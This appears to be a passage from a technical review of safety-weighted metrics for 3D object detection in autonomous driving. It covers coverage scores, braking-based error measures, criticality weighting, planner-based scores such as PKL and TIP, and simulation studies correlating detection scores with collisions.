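Suppose a car is 21 metres straight ahead and a detector reports it 1.5 metres too far away, at 22.5 metres. The distance ratio is 21/22.5 ≈ 0.93. At the reported distance, a box of the right size also looks smaller by the same factor in width and height, so it covers about 87% of the car's outline. The score is about 0.81. If the detector instead reports the car 1.5 metres too close, the ordinary position error is the same, but the score is 1.

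Liao and colleagues average the coverage score with the NDS because coverage alone would give a perfect score to a detector that put every box right in front of the bumper, which would keep the vehicle from ever moving. Coverage also applies only to boxes that match a real object, so the NDS has to account for objects the detector misses completely.

Liao and colleagues compared a vehicle's own lidar with a system that adds roadside lidar. Among objects visible from the vehicle, adding the roadside lidar raised mAP from 57.0% to 67.5%. They then changed the matching rule to give more weight to the parts of an object nearer the vehicle, and the scores became 55.1% and 55.8%, cutting the lead from 10.5 points to 0.7. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the vehicle.

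### Safety zones

Some researchers count only the errors inside a defined zone instead of giving errors a sliding weight. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) draw the zone's border by reachability analysis, which calculates where vehicles could go within the limits of their steering, acceleration and braking. Unlike time to collision, which is undefined for an oncoming car in the next lane as long as it drives straight, this method accounts for the danger that the car could swerve.

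*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these zones for taking more than 200 seconds to calculate in advance. That matters little for scoring recorded drives, since a developer can calculate the zones once and reuse them. Deciding how much movement to allow for is harder, because a zone that covers everything each road user could physically do takes up most of the street.

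### Speed lost to phantoms and braking needed after misses

A false detection can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, and a missed object can force it to brake hard later. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure these two kinds of error separately, in physical units.

For each frame with a phantom, they calculate the steady braking that would just avoid hitting it:

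a = (v − v_p)² / (2 [R − (v − v_p) t])

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v_p the speed at which the phantom appears to move, R its distance and t the reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Take a vehicle at 8 m/s with a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead. It covers 2.4 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 22.6 metres:

a = 8² / (2 × 22.6) ≈ 1.4 m/s²

Even gentle braking can greatly reduce a vehicle's speed if a phantom object persists. The False Speed Reduction (FSR) measures this by multiplying the average required braking by the phantom's duration. In a nuScenes recording, the tracker AB3DMOT reported a phantom about 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds while the vehicle drove at about 8 m/s. The required braking never rose above 1.6 m/s², but the FSR reached 7.2 m/s, almost the vehicle's whole speed.

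For a miss, the measure is the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR), the hardest braking needed at any moment while the object is missing. It takes account of the object's own acceleration a_o, which is negative if the object is braking. With Δv for the vehicle's speed minus the object's, the equations of Kaul and colleagues reduce to:

a = (Δv − a_o t)² / (2 [R − Δv t + ½ a_o t²]) − a_o

If the object keeps a steady speed, this is the same as the phantom formula. The researchers cap the result at 10 m/s², about the limit of emergency braking.

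In their example from the Argoverse 2 dataset, the detector BEVFusion missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for 16 seconds. The required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s² in the first five seconds, then fell to zero as both cars slowed and stopped. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical from 4 m/s² upwards, so this one was only moderate on their scale. But the recorded vehicle slowed down, presumably because its driver had seen the car ahead. A vehicle that relied on BEVFusion might not have slowed, and the required braking would then have kept rising. MDR can therefore understate the danger of a long miss.

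A third measure, Lateral Evasion Acceleration, gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object. Moving 2.3 metres sideways in two seconds, for example, takes 2 × 2.3/2² = 1.15 m/s². In one nuScenes scene, a missed car in the same lane had an MDR at the 10 m/s² cap, but a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough to avoid it. The calculation does not account for whether the next lane was free.

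Kaul and colleagues report that 65% to 93% of errors in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 fall below their critical thresholds, which are 4 m/s² for misses and 2.5 m/s for phantoms. Their detailed results range more widely, from 68% of BEVFusion's missed trucks in nuScenes to more than 99% of some detectors' phantom cars in Argoverse 2. By these thresholds, most errors that lower an ordinary score would hardly have affected the drive.

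The results for cars in nuScenes also show why a single count can mislead:

| System | Phantoms | Total FSR (m/s) | Misses | Critical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 696 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 764 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 919 |

CenterPoint reported more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms would have slowed the vehicle less. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but the most critical misses. The confidence threshold may explain part of these differences. It was 0.1 for all three detectors, and the same value can make one detector report few objects and another report many. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint had a higher total FSR for cars than AB3DMOT, the reverse of their order here.

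The FSR is given in units of speed, but it can exceed the speed any car could lose. The highest value for one phantom was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. This happens partly because the recorded vehicle never slows down for the phantom, so the calculation counts the same braking again in every frame. The calculation also averages the required braking over only the frames that need it, then multiplies by the phantom's full duration. If a phantom lasts ten seconds and requires braking at 2 m/s² for half a second, the vehicle would lose 1 m/s, but the FSR is 20 m/s.

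MDR can overstate danger too. Suppose the vehicle and a missed car 21 metres ahead are both travelling at 13.9 m/s, and the car brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives 4.03 m/s², just over the critical threshold. But the formula as printed has the car still decelerating after it stops, and so rolling backwards. If the car stays where it stops, the vehicle only needs to brake at 2.4 m/s².

### Thresholds set by hand

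All of these scores contain hand-chosen numbers. EPSM divides its scale into five bands with verbal labels, much as Volk and colleagues did, but assigns the labels differently. A score of 0.5 was "good" in the 2020 version and is "bad" in EPSM, although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries.

The choice of thresholds can matter more than the choice of detector. Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues check whether the vehicle and the object could meet within five seconds. They allow each a sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s², which can move it ½ × 2 × 5² = 25 metres in that time, so two vehicles driving in parallel 50 metres apart count as able to meet. In their results, 98% of misses passed this check, and about 90% of the critical missed cars in nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path. When a stricter check assumed that everyone would continue as before, 2% passed.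 Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their measures for finding errors that deserve a closer look, not for certifying a vehicle.

Defenders of weighting can answer that ordinary scores also rest on an arbitrary choice, which is to weight all errors equally. Ceccarelli and Montecchi add that the limits should come from the intended use, since a delivery robot and a motorway lorry need to see different things. This is a good answer if the developer fixes the limits before seeing the results. Otherwise, a supplier could pick from 1,500 combinations one that ranks its own detector first. Developers can also derive the limits from the vehicle's required behaviour, or report whether a ranking holds across a range of limits.

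### Disagreement about which objects are critical

The quality of a weighted score depends on its measure of criticality, and the measures disagree. Gamerdinger and colleagues (2026) applied several of them to about 5.5 million labelled objects from DeepAccident. Two of them, TTA and SACRED, flagged nearly every object as critical, so a score weighted by either would be close to an unweighted one.

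The study compared each measure with a set of labels:

| Measure | Flagged objects that were critical | Critical objects that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 99% | 8% |
| RSS distances | 70% | 24% |
| SACRED | 8% | 80% |
| TTA | 8% | 97% |

Almost all the objects that time to collision flagged were critical, but it missed more than 90% of the critical objects. It missed 97% of critical pedestrians because it assumes they keep walking in a straight line. The researchers' own measure for pedestrians allows for sudden turns and treats anyone nearby on the road as critical. It found 45% of the critical pedestrians, compared with 28% for RSS.

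These figures depend on the labels, and there is no agreed definition of a critical object. The researchers built one set of labels from time to collision, RSS and a third measure, and another from the area each road user could reach. They then tested time to collision, RSS and a pedestrian measure that also relies on reachable areas. A measure that resembles the labels will score well against them. The study's best result, an F1 score of 0.94 for a learned classifier, has a further weakness because the researchers chose the classifier's decision threshold on the test data.

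A 2025 comparison by some of the same researchers found that no single measure worked well in all kinds of scenario. According to the 2026 study, SACRED did well in that comparison, especially together with a companion set of measures for city streets. The two findings on SACRED are compatible if the 2025 comparison mainly scored measures on how well they caught dangerous objects, since a measure that flags everything will catch them all. Because of the 2025 findings, EPSM combines several measures and takes the highest value. This makes it less likely to miss a dangerous object but more likely to count harmless ones.

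### Evidence from driving outcomes

Most of these studies show that a new score differs from the old one, but that does not show that it predicts safe driving better, because a score with random weights would also produce a different ranking. Ceccarelli and Montecchi, Volk and colleagues, and Kaul and colleagues did not compare their scores with how a vehicle drives when it uses the detector's output. However, *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) later applied the Ceccarelli and Montecchi model to navigation.

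Liao and colleagues did make such a comparison. In work from 2024, they measured how closely four scores tracked the collision rates of simulated vehicles. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score predicted the collision rate perfectly:

| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.70 |
| NDS | 0.81 |
| Coverage score alone | 0.81 |
| Average of NDS and coverage score | 0.93 |

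The coverage score alone was no better than the NDS. The improvement came from combining them, which makes sense because the NDS penalises missed objects and phantoms, and the coverage score penalises boxes that are too far away. This is the best evidence that a danger-weighted score can predict driving outcomes, though it comes from the score's designers and from simulation.

Their 2026 paper then uses this kind of correlation to forecast real collisions, which is much less convincing. It estimates that roadside sensors would reduce collisions at one intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year, because they raise a near-side version of mAP by 7.5 points. By the same formula, a rise of 14.6 points would end all collisions there. A correlation across detectors in a simulator cannot support that conclusion. The formula also relies on chance year-to-year variation in collisions at a single intersection,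 which is unrelated to differences between detectors. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

### Training on a danger-weighted score

Developers can also build such weights into the training loss, the quantity that a network is trained to minimise. Coverage alone would be a poor loss, since a network could minimise that loss by predicting enormous boxes. In 2022 Liao and colleagues gave coverage a weight of 20% and an ordinary accuracy loss the other 80%. On a small part of nuScenes, a camera detector trained this way had a much higher safety score than one trained on accuracy alone, and a similar mAP.

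Their later loss measures the overlap between the reported and the real box but gives more weight to the near side. If a car's centre is 12 metres away and its rear is at 10 metres, the rear counts (12/10)² = 1.44 times as much as the centre. The researchers trained each of two camera detectors for six more rounds, with either this loss or the original one. The new loss raised the combined safety score of the detector PGD from 64.2% to 65.4%, and its mAP from 46.9% to 47.6%. The gains are small, but they show that weighting dangerous errors more heavily need not reduce accuracy.

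The result was different when Liao and colleagues added the loss to SparseDrive, an end-to-end system that detects objects and plans a path. The strongest weighting reduced the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 0.111% to 0.078%, but it also reduced the NDS from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer who chose between the two versions by NDS would have picked the one with more collisions. The difference in collisions is only about one planned path in 3,000, although each figure is an average over ten training runs. The test was also open-loop and used nuScenes recordings.

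The new loss works partly by moving predicted boxes closer to the vehicle. This is safer when the box is for a car in front, but it could also make a planner brake too early.

Training a detector on such a score also makes any flaw in the weights more serious. Ceccarelli and Montecchi plan to train a detector to maximise critical average precision, and they expect it to become far less effective at finding objects that don't matter. With a distance limit of 20 metres, those objects would include the car 21 metres ahead travelling at the same speed. If the score is used only for evaluation, a weight of zero just hides a failure to detect that car, but training on the score would also remove any reward for detecting it.

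## Tests of whether a perception error changes the vehicle's plan

The weights in a danger-weighted score are a designer's estimate of which errors matter to the planner. A developer can test whether errors matter more directly by running the planner twice on the same recorded moment, once with the true objects and once with the perception system's output. If the two plans match, the errors probably did not matter at that moment. The test is still open-loop, because the vehicle follows neither plan.

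### Planning KL-divergence

The best-known score of this kind is planning KL-divergence, or PKL, which Philion and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its planner is a neural network that receives a map and the objects from the last two seconds. The network divides the surroundings into squares 30 centimetres wide and estimates the probability that the vehicle will be in each square at each of 16 moments over the next four seconds. It was trained on about 1.2 million recorded car trajectories in nuScenes, so it predicts what a human driver would probably do.

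The score of a detector A at time t is:

PKL(A) = Σ D_KL( p(x_t+Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x_t+Δ | objects reported by A) )

Here x_t+Δ is the vehicle's position Δ seconds later, and the sum runs over the 16 moments. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit, so a lower PKL is better.

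For example, suppose the vehicle can be in only two places in two seconds' time, one if it drives on and a closer one if it brakes. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to braking. If a phantom object ahead changes these to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76. If the phantom is beside the road and the probabilities stay the same, the divergence is 0.

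Philion and colleagues derive the formula from a broader measure of how perception errors change the future of everyone in the scene. To make that measure calculable, they assume that nobody reacts to anyone else during the four seconds. The other road users then move the same way regardless of what the vehicle perceives, so their terms cancel and only the vehicle's plan remains. The assumption is reasonable for a second or so, but in four seconds a driver behind can brake or a pedestrian can step back. The score also leaves out any rear-end collision that a false stop might cause.

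In tests with artificial errors, PKL reacted more strongly than the NDS to errors in heading. Unlike the NDS, it also worsened most when the deleted vehicles were close or fast. No weight for distance or speed was set by hand, so the planner must have learned their importance from the recorded driving. Another test placed a phantom at each point of a grid around the autonomous vehicle, and the most damaging positions were mostly along its likely path.

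PKL scores were also sensible for real detection errors. The detector Megvii got its worst PKL in a scene where a false detection directly in front of the vehicle made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, so the planner predicted that the vehicle would stop. Its best PKL came while the vehicle was waiting at a traffic light. Megvii detected several nonexistent pedestrians in that scene, but they did not change the plan.

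### The human study

Philion and colleagues also asked people which errors looked more dangerous. They made pairs of short animations of the same scene with different random errors. Each version had slightly shifted boxes, a 5% chance of missing each object, and exactly one phantom per frame. The researchers chose pairs that PKL and the NDS ranked in opposite order of danger. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then picked the version they thought was more dangerous. Of the 730 responses, which covered 75 scenes, 79% matched the PKL ranking and 21% matched the NDS ranking.

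This result is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each scene counted as one vote, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. But the study included only disagreements, so it does not show how often the NDS is misleading. The NDS is also meant to score a whole dataset, and the researchers had to adapt it for two-second clips. Since every frame had one phantom, many pairs probably differed mainly in where the phantom was, which the NDS ignores. A simple weight for distance might have done nearly as well.

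Some of the workers' comments showed that they understood the task, but others described the car as having really hit something, and Philion and colleagues doubt that all the workers knew what they were judging. At best, agreement with lay judges shows that a score matches common intuitions about danger. That has some value, because the intended specification of safe driving is what ordinary people want the vehicle to do. But a person watching a two-second clip does not know how the planner will respond or how quickly the vehicle can stop, so the study cannot show that a detector with a better PKL would cause fewer crashes.

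### PKL on the nuScenes leaderboard

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, computed PKL for every detector submitted to the nuScenes detection challenge. The ranking by PKL was close to the ranking by mAP, with a correlation of 0.93. Among detectors with an mAP above 45%, the correlation was only 0.47, so a developer choosing between strong detectors would often choose differently by PKL than by mAP. The lower correlation does not mean that mAP becomes a worse measure above 45%, because correlations usually fall when the range is narrower.

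Rain and darkness affected the two scores differently:

| Scenes | Megvii mAP | Megvii PKL | MonoDIS mAP | MonoDIS PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 0.77 | 30% | 1.79 |
| Rain | 42% | 1.12 | 28% | 2.52 |
| Night | 37% | 0.30 | 8% | 1.22 |

At night, MonoDIS lost almost three-quarters of its mAP, yet its PKL improved. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. PKL therefore depends on how difficult the driving is as well as how good the detector is. It can be used to compare two detectors on the same scenes, but not to show that a detector is safer by night than by day. Megvii's PKL was likewise only 0.13 when the vehicle was stationary. At junctions, PKL worsened for all three detectors examined closely, although mAP hardly changed.

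PKL also depends on the confidence threshold, as the vehicle's driving does, but average precision does not. With a threshold of 0.3 for cars, Megvii's PKL was 0.77. It rose to 1.35 at a threshold of 0.1, which let in more phantom cars, and to 2.61 at 0.9, which removed too many real ones.

### Errors that change the planner's comparison of options

PKL compares the plans but not the reasons for choosing them. Many planners give each possible action a utility, a number for how good the result would be, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), Li and Yang, of the self-driving company QCraft, measure how much a perception error shifts the comparison between the actions' expected utilities.

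In their example, a car 2 metres wide approaches a traffic cone. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 if it does not. Braking hard always has a utility of −5. The cone is really 2 to 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line, so driving on is better by 5. The table compares this with two possible errors, the first of which is from the paper:

| Reported position of the cone | Driving on | Braking | Advantage of driving on |
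|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 m left (correct) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 0–1 m left | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| 2–3 m right | 0 | −5 | 5 |

A perception error of 2 metres makes the car brake unnecessarily, but an error of about 5 metres that puts the cone on the wrong side of the road does not change the car's plan.

In general, if p(s) is the true probability of a situation s and q(s) is the probability according to perception, the error changes the advantage of the best action a* over another action a by:

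Σ [q(s) − p(s)] × [U(s, a*) − U(s, a)]

If the two brackets are treated as vectors, the sum is their inner product, so only the part of the error that lies along the utility difference affects the result. Li and Yang call this part the planning-critical error and the perpendicular part the planning-invariant error. Their score, called TIP after the paper's title, is the largest loss in a*'s advantage over any alternative.

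A planning-critical error can help the planner. Suppose the cone is really somewhere within 1.5 metres of the centre line, which makes braking better by 1.7. If perception reports it within half a metre of the line, the advantage of braking rises to 5. The planner makes the same correct choice by a wider margin, and TIP does not penalise the error.

Li and Yang argue that PKL can overlook a harmful error because the final path hardly changes. In one of their recordings, the vehicle was slowing down behind another car when the perception system falsely detected an object close ahead. The planned positions changed little, and PKL was only 0.8. But the planned braking was so abrupt that jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 0.7 to 76 m/s³. TIP gave the error a loss of 115, which is severe on its scale.

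In another case, phantom cars appeared on both sides of the vehicle and it kept going straight. PKL was again close to zero, while TIP recorded a loss of 62. It is less clear that this error matters, because an error that does not change the vehicle's movement has not yet done any harm. But TIP reflects that the planner had fewer options, which would matter if something appeared ahead and the vehicle needed to swerve.

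The two scores also rank misses differently. Li and Yang simulated a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s that needed about 30 metres to stop. Under PKL, missing a stationary car was worse the closer the car was. Under TIP, the worst miss was at 30 metres, because the vehicle would have hit a car 20 metres away even if it had detected the car. TIP's ranking is correct if all collisions are equally bad. But with 20 metres to brake, the vehicle would hit the car at about 8 m/s instead of 14 m/s, so under a planner that accounts for severity, the closer miss should count as serious too.

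Li and Yang also tracked a detector through 15 rounds of training. The NDS tended to rise until the end, while PKL and TIP barely improved after the seventh round, and some of the middle versions scored better on both than the last. A developer who kept the version with the highest NDS would therefore have picked a worse one for this planner. But when Li and Yang compared three finished detectors, all three metrics ranked them in the same order.

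In the TIP paper's own human study, ten drivers judged 258 pairs of recorded scenarios with real perception errors. They agreed with TIP over the NDS 82% of the time and with TIP over PKL 61% of the time. This study is more relevant than the earlier one because the judges were drivers and the errors were real, but TIP's advantage over PKL is modest.

### Removing unimportant objects before planning

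If some objects do not matter to the plan, removing them from the object list might help the planner. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested this in *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance* (2024), using their criticality weights, which depend on an object's distance, course and time to collision. They first discarded every detected object below a set criticality. They then tried a rule that combines criticality with confidence, so that an unimportant object needs a higher confidence than an important one to stay on the list. For example, with a normal threshold of 0.65 and a correction factor of 1.3, an unimportant object needs a confidence of 0.65 × 1.3 ≈ 0.85 and an important one needs 0.65/1.3 = 0.5.

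They ran six detectors on ten nuScenes scenes and passed the results to the PKL planner:

| Detector | mAP | Mean PKL without the rule | Mean PKL with the combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSN | 46% | 3.49 | 3.25 |
| FCOS3D | 32% | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| PGD | 35% | 4.78 | 4.62 |
| SECFPN | 35% | 65.56 | 37.11 |
| PointPillars | 35% | 78.33 | 40.14 |
| REG | 45% | 78.95 | 42.56 |

The last three detectors improved greatly, but they all started with a mean PKL above 54.63, the value Guo and colleagues report for an empty object list on the full validation set. The planner would therefore probably have done better with no objects at all. With the simpler filter, the best settings for these detectors kept little except objects very close to the vehicle. The gains may reflect a fault in these detectors' output, or in how it reached the planner, more than they reflect criticality. The other three detectors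 improved by between 3% and 7%. Ceccarelli and Montecchi chose the settings by trying many combinations on the same ten scenes, so part of these small gains may be luck. With the simpler filter, the worst single result became worse for some detectors.

*Object criticality for safer navigation* tested keeping every highly critical object, however low its confidence. For REG, this worsened the mean PKL from 79 to 81 because it let in more phantom objects. But in one scene, it corrected a dangerous miss by restoring a bus that the ordinary threshold had removed, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one.

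### When a changed plan is not dangerous

PKL does not distinguish a dangerous change of plan from a harmless one. In the example with two possible positions, a phantom turned a 90% chance of driving on into a 90% chance of braking, for a PKL of 1.76. If there is a real car ahead, the correct plan might have a 90% chance of braking. If perception misses the car and the chance of braking falls to 10%, PKL is also 1.76, even though the vehicle is now likely to drive into the car.

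Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared PKL with a criticality-weighted score on 894 nuScenes frames and found a correlation of only 0.32. In one scene, the vehicle was turning right at a junction while another car passed in front of it. When the researchers deleted this car, the closest one, from a detector's output, PKL improved from 3.67 to 3.31, presumably because the deletion happened to offset another error. The researchers recommend using both scores, partly because the criticality model has separate figures for misses and phantoms.

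*Object criticality for safer navigation* proposes also checking, at every quarter of a second, whether the planner's most likely position overlaps the true box of another vehicle at that moment. An overlap means the plan may lead to a collision. This check would distinguish the missed car from the phantom in the example, but the recorded vehicles cannot react, so some overlaps would never become real collisions.

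TIP offers another answer, because a planner's utilities can penalize a collision far more than an unnecessary stop. Someone still has to choose those utilities, so the problem of hand-set weights remains. But the utilities also control how the vehicle drives, so the developer has a strong reason to get them right.

### Where an unseen object would change the action

The tests so far need ground truth to show what perception missed. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, published in November, instead find the places where a missed object would matter, before anyone knows whether there is one. They insert hypothetical objects into the scene and see whether the planner's action changes. The set of object positions and motions that change it is the decision-sensitivity field:

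Z(S) = { x : π(S ∪ {o_x}) ≠ π(S) }

S is the current object list, π is the planner, and o_x is a hypothetical object with position and motion x.

Their main planner has three actions. By default it keeps its speed. It slows down if stopping before an object in its path requires braking at 1 m/s² or more, and brakes hard if that requires 3.5 m/s² or more. At 10 m/s, ignoring any safety margin, it slows down for a stationary object within 10²/(2 × 1) = 50 metres and brakes hard for one within 10²/(2 × 3.5) ≈ 14 metres. If the vehicle is keeping its speed, the field is the 50 metres of road ahead. If it is already slowing down, the field is only the first 14 metres. If it is braking hard, the field is empty because the planner has no stronger action.

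To save computing power, the vehicle first runs its detector on a small, low-resolution copy of the camera image. It then examines at higher resolution only the parts of the image that cover the field and the detections that justify the current action, since those detections might be phantoms. If this changes the action, the field changes too, and the process repeats until there is nothing new to examine.

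Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the result is the same action that the planner would choose if the detector had examined the whole image at the higher resolution. The proof has four conditions:

1. If several unseen objects would each leave the action unchanged, they also leave it unchanged together.
2. The detections that justify the action are enough to sustain it without the others, even if there is one unseen object outside the field.
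3. The detector finds the same objects in a part of the image as it would in the whole image.
4. The examined parts include every object in the field that the detector would find in the whole image.

The first two conditions hold for this planner because only the object that requires the hardest braking affects its action. The other two hold only approximately on real images. The theorem also does not guarantee that the action is right. If the detector would miss a pedestrian even at the higher resolution, the method can make the same mistake.

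On recorded drives, the method chose the same action as the whole-image detector in 98.7% of frames from nuScenes, 98.2% from Argoverse 2 and 97.5% from Argoverse-HD, using about a quarter of the pixels. Most frames require no braking, so even the low-resolution image alone led to the same action in 92.7%, 85.3% and 78.8% of frames. A harder test counts only objects that required braking and were missing from the low-resolution detections. The method found 41%, 51% and 75% of these objects, and the whole-image detector found 43%, 55% and 75%.

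Pham Cong and colleagues then tested braking in the simulator CARLA on 155 routes, each with three sets of traffic, for 465 drives in total. A separate program steered the vehicle.

| Detector input | Missed braking episodes per drive | Unnecessary hard braking per drive | Drives with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution only | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| Whole image | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
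| Guided by the planner | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

The reduction in unnecessary hard braking is statistically significant, but the collision counts, two and five, are too small to show a difference. Three false emergency stops per drive would also be unacceptable on a real road. The researchers state that the experiment characterises braking behaviour, not driving safety. The vehicle had one camera and could not steer around obstacles, and braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on these routes.

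The field could also be useful for scoring. Weast proposed counting only the perception failures that could stop a vehicle from complying with its safety model. For any planner, a developer could similarly count only the misses inside the field, without choosing a distance limit by hand.

### Dependence on the planner

Faults in the planner affect the results of all these tests. If a planner ignores pedestrians at the kerb, a detector can miss them without affecting its PKL. A PKL of zero means that the vehicle plans as it would with perfect perception, but that plan may still be bad.

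The PKL planner has weaknesses. The position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from where the vehicle went. It is also not given the vehicle's route, so at a junction it has to predict whether the vehicle will turn. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the route and more of each object's past movement. Li and Yang found that the planner sometimes seemed to allow for reversing, which made objects behind a vehicle matter when they should not have.

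QCraft tests its planner thoroughly before using it to evaluate perception. In a weekly road test of 10,000 miles, the planner drove about 111 miles between human interventions. The drives used to validate the PKL planner total less than 200 miles, so QCraft's test is a much better check. Still, a planner that needs help about every 111 miles is far from driving alone.

Detecting an object that the planner ignores would not make the current vehicle any safer, so defenders of these scores can also argue that the vehicle's own faults belong in the test. But including those faults makes the score a poor guide to what the detector will need to find once the planner improves.

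Results for one planner may also not hold for another. Pham Cong and colleagues tested a braking planner that follows the curve of the road, but examined the parts of the image that mattered to their original planner, which assumes a straight path. The share of braking episodes that were justified was 14 to 22 percentage points lower than when they examined the parts that mattered to the curve-following planner. With a third planner, which reacts to time to collision, examining the parts that mattered to that planner gave 89.9% agreement on Argoverse-HD, while examining the whole image at medium resolution gave 96.3%.

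Li and Yang therefore advise comparing scores only when they come from the same planner. A carmaker following this advice would test with the planner in its own vehicles and repeat the test when that planner changes. These tests can be slow, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi used only ten scenes because trying all their settings on the full validation set would have taken months. A supplier that sells one perception system to several carmakers would need access to each carmaker's planner. Otherwise, it could at least check whether its detectors keep the same ranking with several planners.

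## Simulation studies of detection scores and driving outcomes

Feeding a detector's output to a planner shows how perception errors change the plan, but not what happens when a vehicle follows it. In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle follows the plan and researchers can count the collisions. They can repeat the drive with many detectors and the same planner to check whether detectors with better scores also lead to safer driving.

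### Sixteen detectors and one planner

Schreier and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind in 2023. Several researchers had already proposed replacements for mAP, but none had shown quantitatively that the new score was more closely related to driving performance than mAP. Schreier and colleagues trained eight lidar detectors of different designs on data from the CARLA simulator and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave 16 detectors. They used the same tracker, planner (PlanT) and controller with every detector. The simulator provided the location of the vehicle's lane and the colour of the traffic lights, so the detector only had to find other road users.

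A simulated car drove 36 routes with each detector, each about 1.5 kilometres long, through dense traffic in six towns. The researchers recorded the number of collisions and the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules. They averaged each detector's results over the routes to get one data point per detector, then correlated each detection score with each outcome. The table gives the correlations without their signs.

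| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two planner-based displacement scores measure how far PlanT's planned positions move when it receives the detector's output instead of the true objects. One averages this distance over all the positions, and the other uses only the last position.

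All five scores correlated well with both outcomes, the NDS most strongly. The NDS also did better than mAP in later simulations by Liao and colleagues. Part of the advantage may come from the matching rule. Schreier and colleagues' version of the NDS accepted a match within 1 metre, while their average precision required a 70% overlap. When they removed the NDS's measures of position, size, heading and speed, its correlation with the driving score was still 0.82. They take this as support for matching by distance, although a lead of 0.02 among 16 detectors is very small.

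They also tried a simple danger weight, one divided by the object's distance. This raised the correlation between average precision and collisions from 0.903 to 0.955, the strongest they report, but lowered the correlation with the driving score. The researchers suggest that many collisions happen because the detector misses something directly ahead, which this weighting penalises heavily. The weighting also favours detectors that make the vehicle drive defensively, and those vehicles complete less of the route. The collision result is useful evidence for danger-weighted scores because the researchers had no score of their own to promote.

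### What sixteen detectors can show

A correlation from 16 points is uncertain. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to transform the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, add and subtract the margin of error, and transform back. For the NDS and the driving score:

- z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.852/0.148) ≈ 1.263
- standard error = 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√13 ≈ 0.277
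- range for z = 1.263 ± 1.96 × 0.277, or about 0.720 to 1.807
- range for r = about 0.62 to 0.95

The same calculation gives 0.51 to 0.93 for average precision and 0.47 to 0.92 for average displacement. The study is therefore good evidence that better detection scores went with better driving in this simulator, but weak evidence about which score is best. The overlap between these ranges doesn't prove that the scores are equally good. All the scores describe the same detectors, so a proper test of the difference would also need the correlations between the scores.

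Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The calculation assumes 16 independent detectors, but the two versions of each design share their architecture and the first 36 hours of training. If each pair counted as a single independent point, giving eight in total, the interval for the NDS would run from 0.37 to 0.97.

The detection scores also came from the same drives as the outcomes. Suppose a detector reports a phantom object and the vehicle stops for it for a minute. The phantom appears in hundreds of frames of the log, which lowers the detector's precision, and the stop reduces the share of the route completed. A developer would normally score detectors on a fixed recording and want to know how well a vehicle using them will drive somewhere else. The correlation could well be lower in that case, because a single incident would no longer affect both the detection score and the driving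 outcome.

The displacement scores did worse even though PlanT both produced them and drove the vehicle, which should have helped them. Using a planner therefore does not by itself make a score better. But Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, which compares probabilities instead of distances. Average displacement gives the same penalty to a plan that passes half a metre too close to a cyclist and one that passes half a metre too far away, and it averages a second of missed braking with minutes of ordinary driving. PKL may share some of these weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't show how large they are.

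### Detector improvements with two planners

Schreier and colleagues warn that a different planner might depend on different information about objects. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested three camera detectors with two planners. The detectors had been trained with other vehicles' cameras and performed poorly with the researchers' own. Instead of retraining them, the team re-rendered the images to resemble those from the original cameras, corrected for camera height, and updated detector memory at the rate used in training.

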